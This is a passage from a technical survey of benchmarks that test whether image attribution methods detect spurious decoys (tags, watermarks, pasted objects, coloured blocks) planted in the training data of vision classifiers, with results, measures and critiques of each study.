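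TCAV did worse here than in the original experiment. For every network trained on tagged images, it gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, even as accuracy on the wrongly tagged images collapsed. De Santis and colleagues trace this to TCAV's last step, which counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a cue that makes a slight difference in every image gets the same score as one that decides every answer. Their own method, Visual-TCAV, applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's feature maps and weights the result by how well each feature map matches the concept. This preserves the size of the effect, and its scores followed the accuracies much more closely than TCAV's did.

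They also repeated the judging task with the language model GPT-5 instead of people. GPT-5 saw explanations from the network trained without tags and the one trained with tags on every image, for 60 images of taxis and cucumbers. It had to say whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right for 98% of the Visual-TCAV explanations, 72% of the Grad-CAM maps and 66% of the Integrated Gradients maps, with "don't know" counted as wrong. The comparison favours Visual-TCAV because it gives a number for each concept, so GPT-5 only had to pick the larger one. It had to judge the maps by eye, as an auditor would. The paper illustrates two failures, both from the network trained without tags, where the maps did not make clear that the object mattered more.

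### Dogs pasted into scenes

When people judge maps by eye, the map may be wrong or the viewer may misread it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoided relying on a viewer by measuring how much attribution falls on a known region. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into scenes from another, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each object was between a third and a half of the size of the scene and appeared at a random place. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten objects with ten scenes, for a total of 100,000.

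Two networks were trained on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore score the object much higher for the object network than for the scene network, even in the same image.

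The **model contrast score** measures this difference. Rescale each map so that its values run from 0 to 1. Let g(f, x) be the average value of the map for model f and image x over the pixels of the pasted object, and let G(f) be the average of g over the images that the model classifies correctly. If model f₁ needs the object more than model f₂, then

model contrast score = G(f₁) − G(f₂).

A higher score is better. Without taking a difference, a method that gave every pixel zero would seem excellent at ignoring useless objects. The difference also accounts for some methods producing brighter maps than others. The score still assumes that the pasted region is the right place to look, an assumption that later work questions.

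Yang and Kim then varied how informative one object was. They trained ten more scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog is a class-wide decoy for the first network, where only bamboo forest images have one, but is useless for telling classes apart by the tenth, where every image has one. The table gives each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

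| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without it (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes have a dog, and by at most 2 points when seven or more do. Yang and Kim describe the drop as generally shrinking as more classes have a dog, but it looks more like a step. The experiment therefore compares six networks that used the dog with four that hardly did, and is less informative about finer degrees of reliance. Even where the dog was a class-wide decoy, the network recognised 78% of bamboo forests without it.

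TCAV had the highest model contrast scores, closely followed by Grad-CAM, both between the object and scene networks and across the ten dog networks. SmoothGrad came third between the object and scene networks, ahead of the plain gradient. Across the dog networks, the attributions of every method except TCAV and Grad-CAM changed much less than the accuracies did. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, and they still showed the edges of the dog even when every training image had a dog.

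TCAV's success here is consistent with its failure on the letter tags. The dog networks fall into two groups, so a method only has to distinguish some reliance from almost none, and the sign of a derivative can be enough for that. With the letter tags, TCAV also gave the right answer for the network trained without tags, but it failed to rank the networks that had learned the tags to different degrees.

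A method can also be tested on a single network. Yang and Kim compared the scene network's attribution for a region before and after an object was pasted there. The object should score lower than the part of the scene it covers, because it doesn't help the network classify scenes. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this condition most often, while a randomly chosen region would meet it about half the time.

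In a harder test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's output was nearly the same with the dog as without it, though the dog was still plainly visible. Most methods still gave the dog's region, in over 80% of the images, much more attribution than the same region got without the dog. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Yang and Kim point out that methods such as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply by the pixel values, so anything conspicuous is likely to affect them.

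The plain gradient thus raised few false alarms, but its model contrast score was also low, meaning its maps changed little when the dog did matter. An auditor needs a method that does well on both counts, and Grad-CAM was the only map-making method in this benchmark that did. However, the pasted objects were large, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps, while a decoy in a real image may be only a few letters in a corner.

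### A tag, bright lines or an occlusion on chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) tested smaller and more realistic decoys. They trained networks to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They used three decoys that resemble faults in real X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the equipment can cause, and a slanting occlusion across the lower part of the image. For each decoy, they made training sets in which 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive X-rays contained it. None of the negative X-rays did, so at 100% the decoy was class-wide.

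The test images carried the decoy in the same proportion as the training images. As this proportion rose, so did the networks' AUC, which was almost perfect when the proportion reached 100%. Anyone who judged the networks by AUC would have preferred the ones that had learned the decoy.

Sun and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP that works on image patches, and Gifsplanation to a standard network, a ResNet-50. Gifsplanation uses an autoencoder to generate altered versions of an X-ray that the network would classify differently.

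They also tested Attri-Net, which is itself a classifier. For each disease, a generative network produces a map of the changes that would turn the X-ray into one of the opposite class. A logistic regression then makes the diagnosis from that map alone. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable because the map is a step in the computation rather than reconstructed afterwards. But Attri-Net can't be used to audit another network, and its generator's output is as hard to explain as that of any other deep network.

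#### The two measures

**Confounder sensitivity** is the share of the decoy that the map highlights. If D is the set of pixels that the decoy changes and T is the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution,

confounder sensitivity = |D ∩ T| / |D|.

If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 700 of them are in the top tenth of the map's values, the sensitivity is 0.7. A map with random values would score about 0.1. Highlights elsewhere in the image do not lower the score, since the network may be using those regions too. A decoy that covers more than a tenth of the image cannot score 1.

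The other measure compares the explanation of an X-ray that has the decoy with the explanation of the same X-ray without it. It is the **normalised cross-correlation** (NCC) of the two maps. For maps a and b with N pixels, means ā and b̄, and standard deviations σₐ and σ_b,

NCC = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (σₐ σ_b).

The measure is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the decoy changed the network's answer, the explanation should change too, so a low value is better for a decoy model. A method that produced a different random map every time would also get a low value, but its confounder sensitivity would be poor.

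Both measures use only X-rays whose predicted class changes when the decoy is added or removed, up to 100 per evaluation. This paired-input test ensures that the decoy affected the predictions being explained. According to Sun and colleagues, an ideal method would have a sensitivity of 0 and a high NCC for the network trained without decoys. As the share of marked positives grew, the sensitivity would rise and the NCC would fall.

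However, the filter makes the 0% results a weaker test for false alarms than they seem, because it excludes the X-rays on which the network ignored the tag. In the X-rays that remain, adding a tag changed the answer even though the network had never seen tags in training, perhaps because the case was borderline. The tag did influence those answers, so a map that highlights it is not clearly wrong.

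#### The results

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. SHAP detected the hospital tag extremely well but had difficulty with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that the tag is small enough for one of SHAP's patches to cover it, whereas a long thin line would cross many patches without filling any. Attri-Net had the best balance across the three decoys and was the only method to highlight the bright lines in a way people could easily interpret.

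SHAP for images hides patches and runs the network on the altered picture, so it tests the network on inputs unlike those in the training data. Its success is therefore consistent with the result that conditional Shapley values cannot distinguish between models that agree on the data.

The gradient-based methods, which here include Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivities whether or not the network had trained with the decoy, just as it had outlined Yang and Kim's dogs whether or not the network used them. Even with the reservation about the 0% results, an auditor can't use a score that stays the same across all these networks to tell which of them relies on the decoy. Grad-CAM had ranked near the top of the dog benchmark. Its worse result here probably has to do with the size of the decoys, though the two studies also differ in their images and measures.

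In the example maps, SHAP tended to highlight only the decoy, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two classifiers may have worked differently. That makes it hard to tell how much of Attri-Net's advantage comes from better explanations and how much from a classifier that used the X-rays differently.

A later paper on the method, *Attri-Net* (2024), describes the method's maps for a whole class instead of a single X-ray. The researchers again added a tag only to images positive for cardiomegaly, this time with the text "CXR-ROOM1". The text was clearly legible in the model's typical map for cardiomegaly, so a person could have found it without knowing where to look. It was also faintly visible in the map for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not used the tag to mark that disease. They attribute this to a correlation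 between the two conditions, which means a decoy planted in one class can affect a model's diagnosis of another.

#### Why some results at 100% are missing

Some combinations of method and decoy have no results at 100%. Adding or removing the decoy never changed the predicted class, so no X-ray passed the filter.

This is surprising, because the almost perfect AUC indicates that the networks were using the decoy, and a network that has learned "tag means disease" should change its prediction when the tag is removed. Sun and colleagues do not explain the result. One possibility is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the predicted class depends on whether a score crosses a threshold. Suppose a network gives every unmarked X-ray a probability of 0.1 and every marked one 0.4. It ranks all the marked positives above all the negatives, so its AUC is 1. But if the threshold is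 0.5, removing the tag changes no prediction, even though the network relies only on the tag. Comparing the scores instead of the predicted classes would have detected this reliance and kept these X-rays in the test.

The study therefore provides the least evidence about class-wide decoys. Its advice to use SHAP for checking black-box networks rests mainly on networks trained with 20, 50 or 80% of the positives marked. Their training data included many enlarged hearts without the decoy, which pushed them to learn what an enlarged heart looks like. That pressure is much weaker when every positive is marked, so the network's maps could look different.

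### Watermarks on zebras

In a two-class experiment, Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in a random corner of zebra photographs. They varied the share of zebras with a watermark, including 100%, then tested each network on the same photographs both without watermarks and with a watermark on every one.

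When every training zebra had a watermark, the network learned only the watermark. It classified all the watermarked zebras correctly and called every photograph without a watermark a horse, so its accuracy fell from 100% on the set with watermarks to 50% on the set without. One might have expected the same complete reliance from the X-ray networks. As with the letter-tag network, the class without a mark became the default answer.

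Hinns and Martens averaged LRP attributions over named parts of the image rather than looking at single maps. A segmentation program outlined the parts, such as the eyes, mane, hooves and watermark, and they ranked these by average attribution per pixel. The watermark stood out once about 15% of the training zebras had one, but the networks' accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. At 25%, accuracy on the two test sets still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. Above that share, the difference grew to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5.

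Averaged maps can thus reveal a decoy before it lowers accuracy much. They were a poor guide to how far accuracy fell, since the watermark's rank had almost levelled off by the time accuracy began to collapse. The watermark's appearance alone is unlikely to explain the highlights, because all the networks were tested on the same photographs and the watermark ranked lower for those trained with few watermarks. An auditor with a single network could not make that comparison. Hinns and Martens also had to include "watermark" in the list of parts to outline, so this version of the experiment shows that the method can confirm a suspected decoy, but not that it would reveal one nobody suspected.

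Their test also needs marked photographs. Another approach is to examine the training images, which contain the decoy if the model learned it from them. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, first measure how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's parameters. They then compute how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the parts that influenced the answer on the test image. They report that this revealed shortcut patches that ordinary attribution methods had missed.

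### Coloured blocks and the scores of real concepts

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran the most finely graded of these experiments in *Hide and Seek*. They put a block of solid colour at a fixed position in 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each class's training images, using a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier at each of the eleven rates, on both CelebA (celebrity faces) and COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes). To measure reliance on the blocks, they subtracted each classifier's accuracy on images with blocks at its training rate from its accuracy on images without blocks. The difference starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier depends more on the blocks.

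Their method, also called Hide and Seek, is a form of occlusion of named concepts. For a concept such as "smiling", a vision-language model picks the 50 photographs that best match the word and finds the matching patches in each. The method covers those patches and records how far the classifier's predicted probability falls. The concept's score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so concepts with erratic results score lower.

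Tokas and colleagues scored 26 real concepts on CelebA and 103 on COCO-Stuff, and averaged the absolute scores for each classifier. They did not test whether a method highlights the block. A classifier that relies on the blocks makes less use of smiles or hair colour, so the average should fall as the accuracy difference becomes more negative. A good method would therefore show a strong positive correlation between the average score and the accuracy difference.

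Hide and Seek was compared with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models (PCBM). A PCBM is a simpler model that imitates the classifier using named concepts, and its weights serve as the scores. The three PCBM versions in the table use different networks to recognise the concepts.

| Method | Correlation on CelebA | Correlation on COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
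| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, using ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM, using CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM, using SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek had a strong correlation in the right direction on both collections. Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant, which fits its trouble grading the letter-tag networks. Measuring reliance by accuracy avoids a possible bias in the paper's main evaluation, where the standard of comparison came from covering parts of images, much as Hide and Seek does, and so could have favoured that method.

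For an auditor, low scores on real concepts are a much vaguer warning than a bright spot on a block. They could mean that the classifier uses a decoy, that it learned little, or that the list leaves out the concepts it does use. It is also hard to judge whether a score is low without other classifiers to compare. And a method can fail badly once the decoy becomes class-wide. On CelebA, the average score from the PCBM using ResNet-18 jumped at 100%, where the classifier's accuracy on images without blocks had collapsed. Tokas and colleagues explain that this happened because the imitation model's weights became arbitrarily large. An auditor who trusted those scores could have concluded that the classifier most dependent on the blocks relied heavily on real facial features.

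## Bird photographs with random labels: making sure the model uses the decoy

A network trained with a class-wide decoy may not rely on it, so a map that leaves out the decoy may still be correct. In the experiments with captions, tags and pasted dogs, researchers measured after training how much each network depended on the decoy. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) instead changed the training labels so that no network could do well without the decoy, partly in response to an earlier experiment with dogs and birds.

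### Dogs on bamboo, birds on sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) replaced the backgrounds in photographs of dogs and birds, putting every dog in a bamboo forest and every bird against the sky. Each background was therefore a class-wide decoy. A small network trained on 8,600 of these pictures was 97% accurate both on new ones and on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal. They concluded that the network had learned to use the background, and that an ideal map would give all the attribution to the background.

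Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 methods with this ideal map, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. In a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the methods can diagnose a decoy in the background.

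The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears from the scores. One of the two SmoothGrad variants rose from 0.075 to 0.98, the highest score of all, probably because its maps are almost blank apart from a few bright pixels. Such maps are very different from an evenly bright background but very similar to another almost blank map. Neither comparison included a clean network, so it is also unclear whether the background would have stood out less if the network had ignored it.

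Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. One classifier had been trained on photographs in which each of ten breeds had its own background, such as canyons for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The testers saw photographs with the classifier's answers and attribution maps, and rated how ready it was for sale from 1 to 5. The photographs had the same backgrounds as in training, so the testers probably saw little in the answers to suggest a problem.

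With gradient maps, the average rating was 3.88 for a normal classifier and 2.35 for the one trained on the special backgrounds. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.98. But with Integrated Gradients, people rated the normal classifier at 2.81 and the special-background classifier slightly higher, at 3.05. Most people who saw the special-background classifier said the maps had not highlighted what they expected, but they rejected it less firmly than they rejected classifiers that gave wrong answers. Since everyone saw maps, the study cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of noticing that every beagle stood in a canyon.

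### Why accuracy on the backgrounds was not enough

The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for the network to answer correctly, but not that the network ignored the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. It therefore resembled Model C from the two-feature example, which outputs 1 if either the intended feature or the decoy is 1. A map that highlights the dog would be correct for such a network, but would count as an error when compared with the supposedly ideal map. The middling similarity scores could mean that the maps were poor or that the network used the animals too.

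Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's pasted dogs, because a network could always recognise a scene without using the dog. The objection is weaker here, since removing the dog did lower accuracy when only a few scene classes had one. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes a related criticism of another benchmark, which planted a trigger in the images without guaranteeing that the trigger alone changed the prediction.

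A common test of attribution methods deletes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the prediction falls. This test can also give wrong results on networks like Model C. If either of two features is enough for the answer, deleting only one has no effect, so that feature wrongly appears unimportant.

### Deciding the labels by chance

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making the intended feature less useful. For two classes, the procedure has three steps.

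1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for instance by putting a watermark on every positive and leaving the negatives unchanged.
3. Train a network on these images and measure its accuracy on test images prepared in the same way.

A network that ignores the watermark can at best recognise the original class perfectly. The new label matches the original class with probability r, so this network is right with probability r if it answers with the original class and 1 − r if it answers with the other class. Its expected accuracy therefore cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r), and a network that does better must be using the watermark. With more than two classes, the limit is the highest probability of any one new label given any one original class.

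At r = 0.5, the labels are completely random. Suppose the photographs show common terns and Forster's terns, two similar seabirds. A coin toss decides each photograph's label, so about half of each species is positive and half is negative, and the species doesn't help predict the label. The watermark is on every positive photograph and no negative one, which makes it a class-wide decoy and the only useful feature. A network can always be right by using the watermark, but will be right only half the time if it uses the birds alone.

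In the two-feature example, model A uses only the intended feature, B uses only the decoy, and C accepts either. With r = 0.5, all four combinations of the features are equally common, and the correct answer is always the value of the decoy. Model C is wrong on (1, 0), where the intended feature is present and the decoy is absent.

| Probability of keeping the label (r) | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C |
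|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the ordinary case of a class-wide decoy, where the labels are correct and accuracy does not distinguish the models. The guarantee that the model uses the decoy is strongest for random labels and disappears as r approaches 1.

A network could also beat the limit by luck on a small test set. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a network that ignores the decoy has a chance of about 1 in 10⁴⁴ of reaching 95% accuracy. With r = 0.9, the chance rises to a little under 1%.

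*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) calls tests like this "grey box". The researchers know which cue the model must be using, but not how it computes its answer. A "glass box" test uses a model that someone has built by hand and understands completely.

### When the evidence is a missing mark

Zhou and colleagues score a map by its **attribution percentage**, the share of the total attribution that falls on a set of pixels F. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i, then

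attribution percentage = Σ_{i in F} |sᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |sᵢ|.

If a network uses only the decoy, this should be close to 100% for the pixels that contain the decoy. Taking absolute values makes evidence against a class count as much as evidence for it.

The **effective region** of a manipulation is the set of pixels it changes, but a network can also use the absence of a mark. Suppose every positive image has a watermark at the top and every negative image has one at the bottom. A network can classify these images using only the top, labeling an image negative whenever there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image then highlights the top edge, even though the watermark is at the bottom. A test that required the highlight to be on the bottom watermark would reject this map.

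Zhou and colleagues therefore use the **joint effective region**, the union of the effective regions of all the manipulations. In this example it includes both edges, for positives and negatives alike. If only the positives have a watermark, the region is the area where the watermark can appear, and it is the same for images without one. Networks do learn to use missing marks, as the letter-tag network did when it recognised zebras by the absence of other classes' tags.

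Ordinary attribution maps are badly suited to showing that a mark's absence counts as evidence for a class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) explain in *What is Missing?* that a map for the predicted class can only highlight what is in the image, and a mark whose absence supports a class will usually be missing from images of that class. They suggest also computing the attribution for a class on images from other classes. If the absence of a watermark is evidence for "negative", a map of the "negative" score for a watermarked positive image should give the watermark a negative attribution.

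### Five methods on a hundred networks

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, in four pairs that are easy to confuse. A network trained on the correct labels mistook a third of the Forster's terns for common terns, for example. They used five manipulations:

- blurring the outer part of the image
- darkening the centre
- shifting the colours in a vertical stripe
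- adding random pixels in a vertical stripe
- adding a watermark, "IMG" and four digits, at a random place within a rectangle.

The researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. The labels were random (r = 0.5), and every positive example had the manipulation. About 70% of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%, and the researchers made attribution maps only for these. Since the networks could not have reached that accuracy without the decoy, its region should have received almost all of the attribution.

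None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME) consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. LIME did worst, with 49%, probably because its patches did not match the areas the manipulations changed.

SHAP's average hides a large difference between decoys. For watermarks, SHAP put 82% of the attribution in a region covering 31% of the image, so a pixel inside the region received about ten times as much as one outside. For blurring, it put 47% in a region covering 36%, so a pixel inside received only about 1.6 times as much. An auditor would probably notice the watermark but could easily miss the blurring. In MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, Yilun Zhou calls the inconsistency "especially alarming" because nobody knows which kinds of decoy a natural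 dataset contains.

SHAP is the name of several algorithms. The version that did well on chest X-rays hid patches of the image, whereas the one used here averages gradients between the image and a set of reference images, much like Expected Gradients. The similar results for tags and watermarks are encouraging, but they come from different tests.

Across the experiment, an average of 59% of the attribution fell in the region when the manipulation was present and 56% when it was absent, a small gap compared with the difference between watermarks and blurring. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the mark and output "negative" by default when it is missing. LIME has the added difficulty that it can cover a watermark but cannot add one to an image that lacks it. Someone who checks only negatives could still be misled about the reason for the network's output.

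The researchers also made maps at different stages of training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must be making more use of the decoy, so the attribution percentage should rise too. The percentage rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. For the other combinations, the trend was slight or very noisy.

Another 100 runs varied how visible the manipulation was but not its region, for example by setting the watermark's letters between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP generally gave more attribution to more visible manipulations, whereas LIME's and Grad-CAM's attributions changed little. Some of SHAP's success with watermarks may therefore come from their visibility. The experiment cannot show how much, because it has no clean networks for comparison, since a network that ignores the decoy is right only half the time on random labels.

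### How much attribution should the decoy get?

When r is above 0.5, the bird again helps predict the label, so it is less obvious how much attribution the decoy should get. Zhou and colleagues derive a lower limit from Shapley values. They treat the joint effective region, M, and the rest of the image, O, as the two players in a game scored by the network's accuracy.

Let a(S) be the expected accuracy when only the features in S are known. To define it, they take two images that agree on S and compare the network's answer for one with the label of the other. Averaging over the two orders in which the players can join gives

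v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(M)].

Suppose the network's accuracy is p and the classes are equally common. With no features known, the accuracy is a(∅) = ½. With all of them known, it is p. The decoy determines the label, so two images that agree on the decoy have the same label, and a(M) is also p. The rest of the image predicts the label with accuracy at most r, so a(O) ≤ r. Substituting these values gives

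v(M) ≥ ½ (2p − r − ½).

The two values add up to p − ½. Dividing by this sum gives the decoy's share,

share of M ≥ (2p − r − ½) / (2p − 1),

which is 1.5 − r for a perfect network. The decoy's share must therefore be 100% when r = 0.5, at least 70% when r = 0.8 and at least 50% when r = 1.

To compare the methods with this limit, they trained 120 more networks with values of r from 0.5 to 1, using both similar and dissimilar species. All reached at least 95% accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution percentage clearly fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient's percentage also followed the permitted range, but only on marked images. For the other manipulations, the percentages changed little with r.

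In the first experiment, the averages at r = 0.5, where the limit is 100%, show that all five methods violated the limit. A method that gives the decoy about half the attribution regardless of r satisfies the limit at r = 1 only because the limit falls to about that level, so satisfying it there is no evidence that the method has detected anything.

The limit also becomes less informative as r approaches 1. At r = 1, it requires half the attribution to go to the decoy even if the network is clean, because a(M) depends on how well the decoy predicts the label, not on whether the network uses it. The same effect led conditional SHAP to give Models A and B equal scores for both features. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows mechanically from the definition and leave open whether it is reasonable. An auditor should not penalize a method for giving no attribution to an unused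 watermark.

The limit is lenient for r below 1. Perfect accuracy then requires the network to follow the decoy whenever it conflicts with the bird, as Model B does, so the decoy should arguably receive all the attribution even at r = 0.9, where the limit requires only 60%. But a network with 95% accuracy at r = 0.9 could also use both features, as Model C does, so there is no single correct share for it.

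### Letters and boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also control what a network must use, but with entirely artificial images. Each image is a black 64×64-pixel square that may contain a letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, all at random positions, which gives 12 possible combinations. The researchers choose a rule for the labels, train a network on the combinations to which the rule applies, and test it on new images of each of those combinations separately. For the rules they used, the networks were at least 90% accurate on every combination. Because some combinations differ in only one object, the researchers can tell from these results which objects affect the network's answer.

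Two of the rules can be used to compare a decoy model with a clean one. Under the first rule, an image is positive if it has the large box, regardless of the letter. Under the second, an image with a B is positive and an image with an A is negative, regardless of the boxes. If the intended task is to read the letter, the network for the first rule relies entirely on a decoy, while the network for the second ignores it.

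Most of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM, put more than half of the attribution on the correct object on average. The gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvolutional network and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object to the image drew some of the attribution away from the correct object, even though the network still did not use the added one. Only one version of DeepLIFT put more than half of the attribution on the correct object in every combination under both rules.

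Example maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, are direct evidence of false alarms. They highlighted almost every object under every rule. In one image, the large box looked like the most important object even for the network that used only the letter. Someone looking at these maps could not have told the decoy model from the clean one.

Kim and colleagues also tried rules that involve several objects. Under one rule, when the large box is present, the image is positive if the small box is also present and negative if it is not. When the large box is absent, the letter determines the label. Under rules like this, the average share of attribution on the correct objects was mostly below half, and many methods often assigned more attribution to irrelevant objects than to relevant ones.

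For this rule, 13 of 15 versions of the methods did worst on images with the large box and a B but no small box. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as correct in these images. But the network must also detect that the small box is missing, and a missing box with no fixed position has no pixels to highlight. This may make the standard somewhat unfair, but highlighting the letter is still wrong because it has no effect on the answer in these images.

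The methods did worse when the researchers replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. Even under the two simple rules, every method's share on the correct object was far below half in at least one combination. They regard the results on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would do in practice.

### What random labels cost in realism

Random labels and artificial images let researchers know what a map should show, but they also leave no intended feature that predicts the label alongside the decoy. With real class-wide decoys, the network can also learn from the animal or the disease. Yang and Kim's network still recognised most bamboo forests without the dog, and some of the caption networks relied mainly on the picture. In such networks, the attribution for the decoy has to stand out against the attribution for the intended feature.

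Random labels also break the link between the two features, which makes the test easier for some methods. In the two-feature example with r = 0.5, the decoy gives no information about the intended feature. Conditional SHAP then correctly gives Model B a score of (0, ½) on a marked positive and no longer confuses it with Model A. On an ordinary dataset with a class-wide decoy, it confuses the two models again. A method could therefore pass the random-label test and still be unable to distinguish a decoy model from a clean one in an audit.

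Failures are more informative than successes, because if a method gives a blurred region little more attribution than its share of the image's area when blurring is the only useful feature, there is no obvious reason to expect better results when the network can use other features too. Zhou and colleagues concede that their manipulations create artifacts and that the problems may be less severe on natural data. *AttributionLab* (2023) likewise acknowledges that its fully synthetic tests may look primitive compared with real data, but defends them as a controlled setting for examining a method before anyone relies on it.

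Intermediate values of r are a compromise. At r = 0.9, the bird predicts the label nine times out of ten, so the network can use the bird instead of the decoy. Accuracy well above 90% still proves that the network uses the decoy, but not that it uses only the decoy.

Researchers can also keep the correct labels and show that a network relies on the decoy by moving it to the other class in new images. Hesse and colleagues did this with photographs of skin lesions, adding a coloured patch to every benign lesion in the training data and to no malignant one. A network trained without patches was 81% accurate, so the lesions themselves were informative. The network trained with patches was 99% accurate on new images with patches on the benign lesions. Its accuracy was 2% when the patches were on the malignant lesions instead, so it relied almost completely on the patches. They received 40% of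 the attribution when they were on benign lesions and 47% when they were on malignant ones.

They then trained another network with a penalty for attribution on the patch, using maps for the "benign" score of benign images. The patch's share of the attribution fell to 8% on images with the original arrangement. But adding a patch to malignant lesions still cut the network's accuracy on them from 88% to 17%. The network had largely stopped using the patch as a sign of a benign lesion but still used its absence as a sign of a malignant one. Maps of the "malignant" score for benign images showed this as negative attribution on the patch. Extending the penalty to those maps raised the accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%. The penalty had trained the network to keep the patch out of the ordinary maps, so those maps might show a decoy more clearly in a network trained without it.

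## Hand X-rays with a hospital tag: a decoy the auditor does not know about

Researchers who plant a decoy know where to look for it on an attribution map, but an auditor usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag. The paper tests whether explanations would help the engineer find this fault.

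The question arose because the wolf and horse findings suggested that explanations expose decoys, while several user studies had found that people struggle to use explanations to find a model's faults. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible decoy that someone already suspects, but do not reliably reveal one that nobody suspects. Their experiments give good reason to distrust attribution maps, but the measure meant to represent the unsuspecting auditor is hard to interpret. The strongest evidence against the maps comes from clean models, whose maps look much like those of decoy models.

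### Planting the decoys

The experiments used three image datasets. The largest had 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the networks sorted into five age groups from infancy to after puberty. The second had 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and the third had photographs of ten dog breeds.

In each collection, the researchers added a class-wide decoy, meaning one that appears in all the training images of one class and in no other class. The decoy was a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The marked class was pre-puberty for hands and grade 2 for knees. The researchers call the tag and the stripes visible and the blur non-visible.

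To check that a network relied on its decoy, the researchers used a paired-input test. They took images without the decoy that the network did not assign to the decoy's class, added the decoy, and counted how many the network now assigned to that class. If f(x) is the predicted class and j is the decoy's class, then

spurious score = P( f(x with the decoy) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

Suppose a network labels 40 of 200 unmarked hand X-rays pre-puberty. The test drops those 40 and adds a tag to the other 160. If the network now labels 144 of the 160 pre-puberty, its score is 144/160 = 0.9, and if it labels only 8 that way, its score is 8/160 = 0.05.

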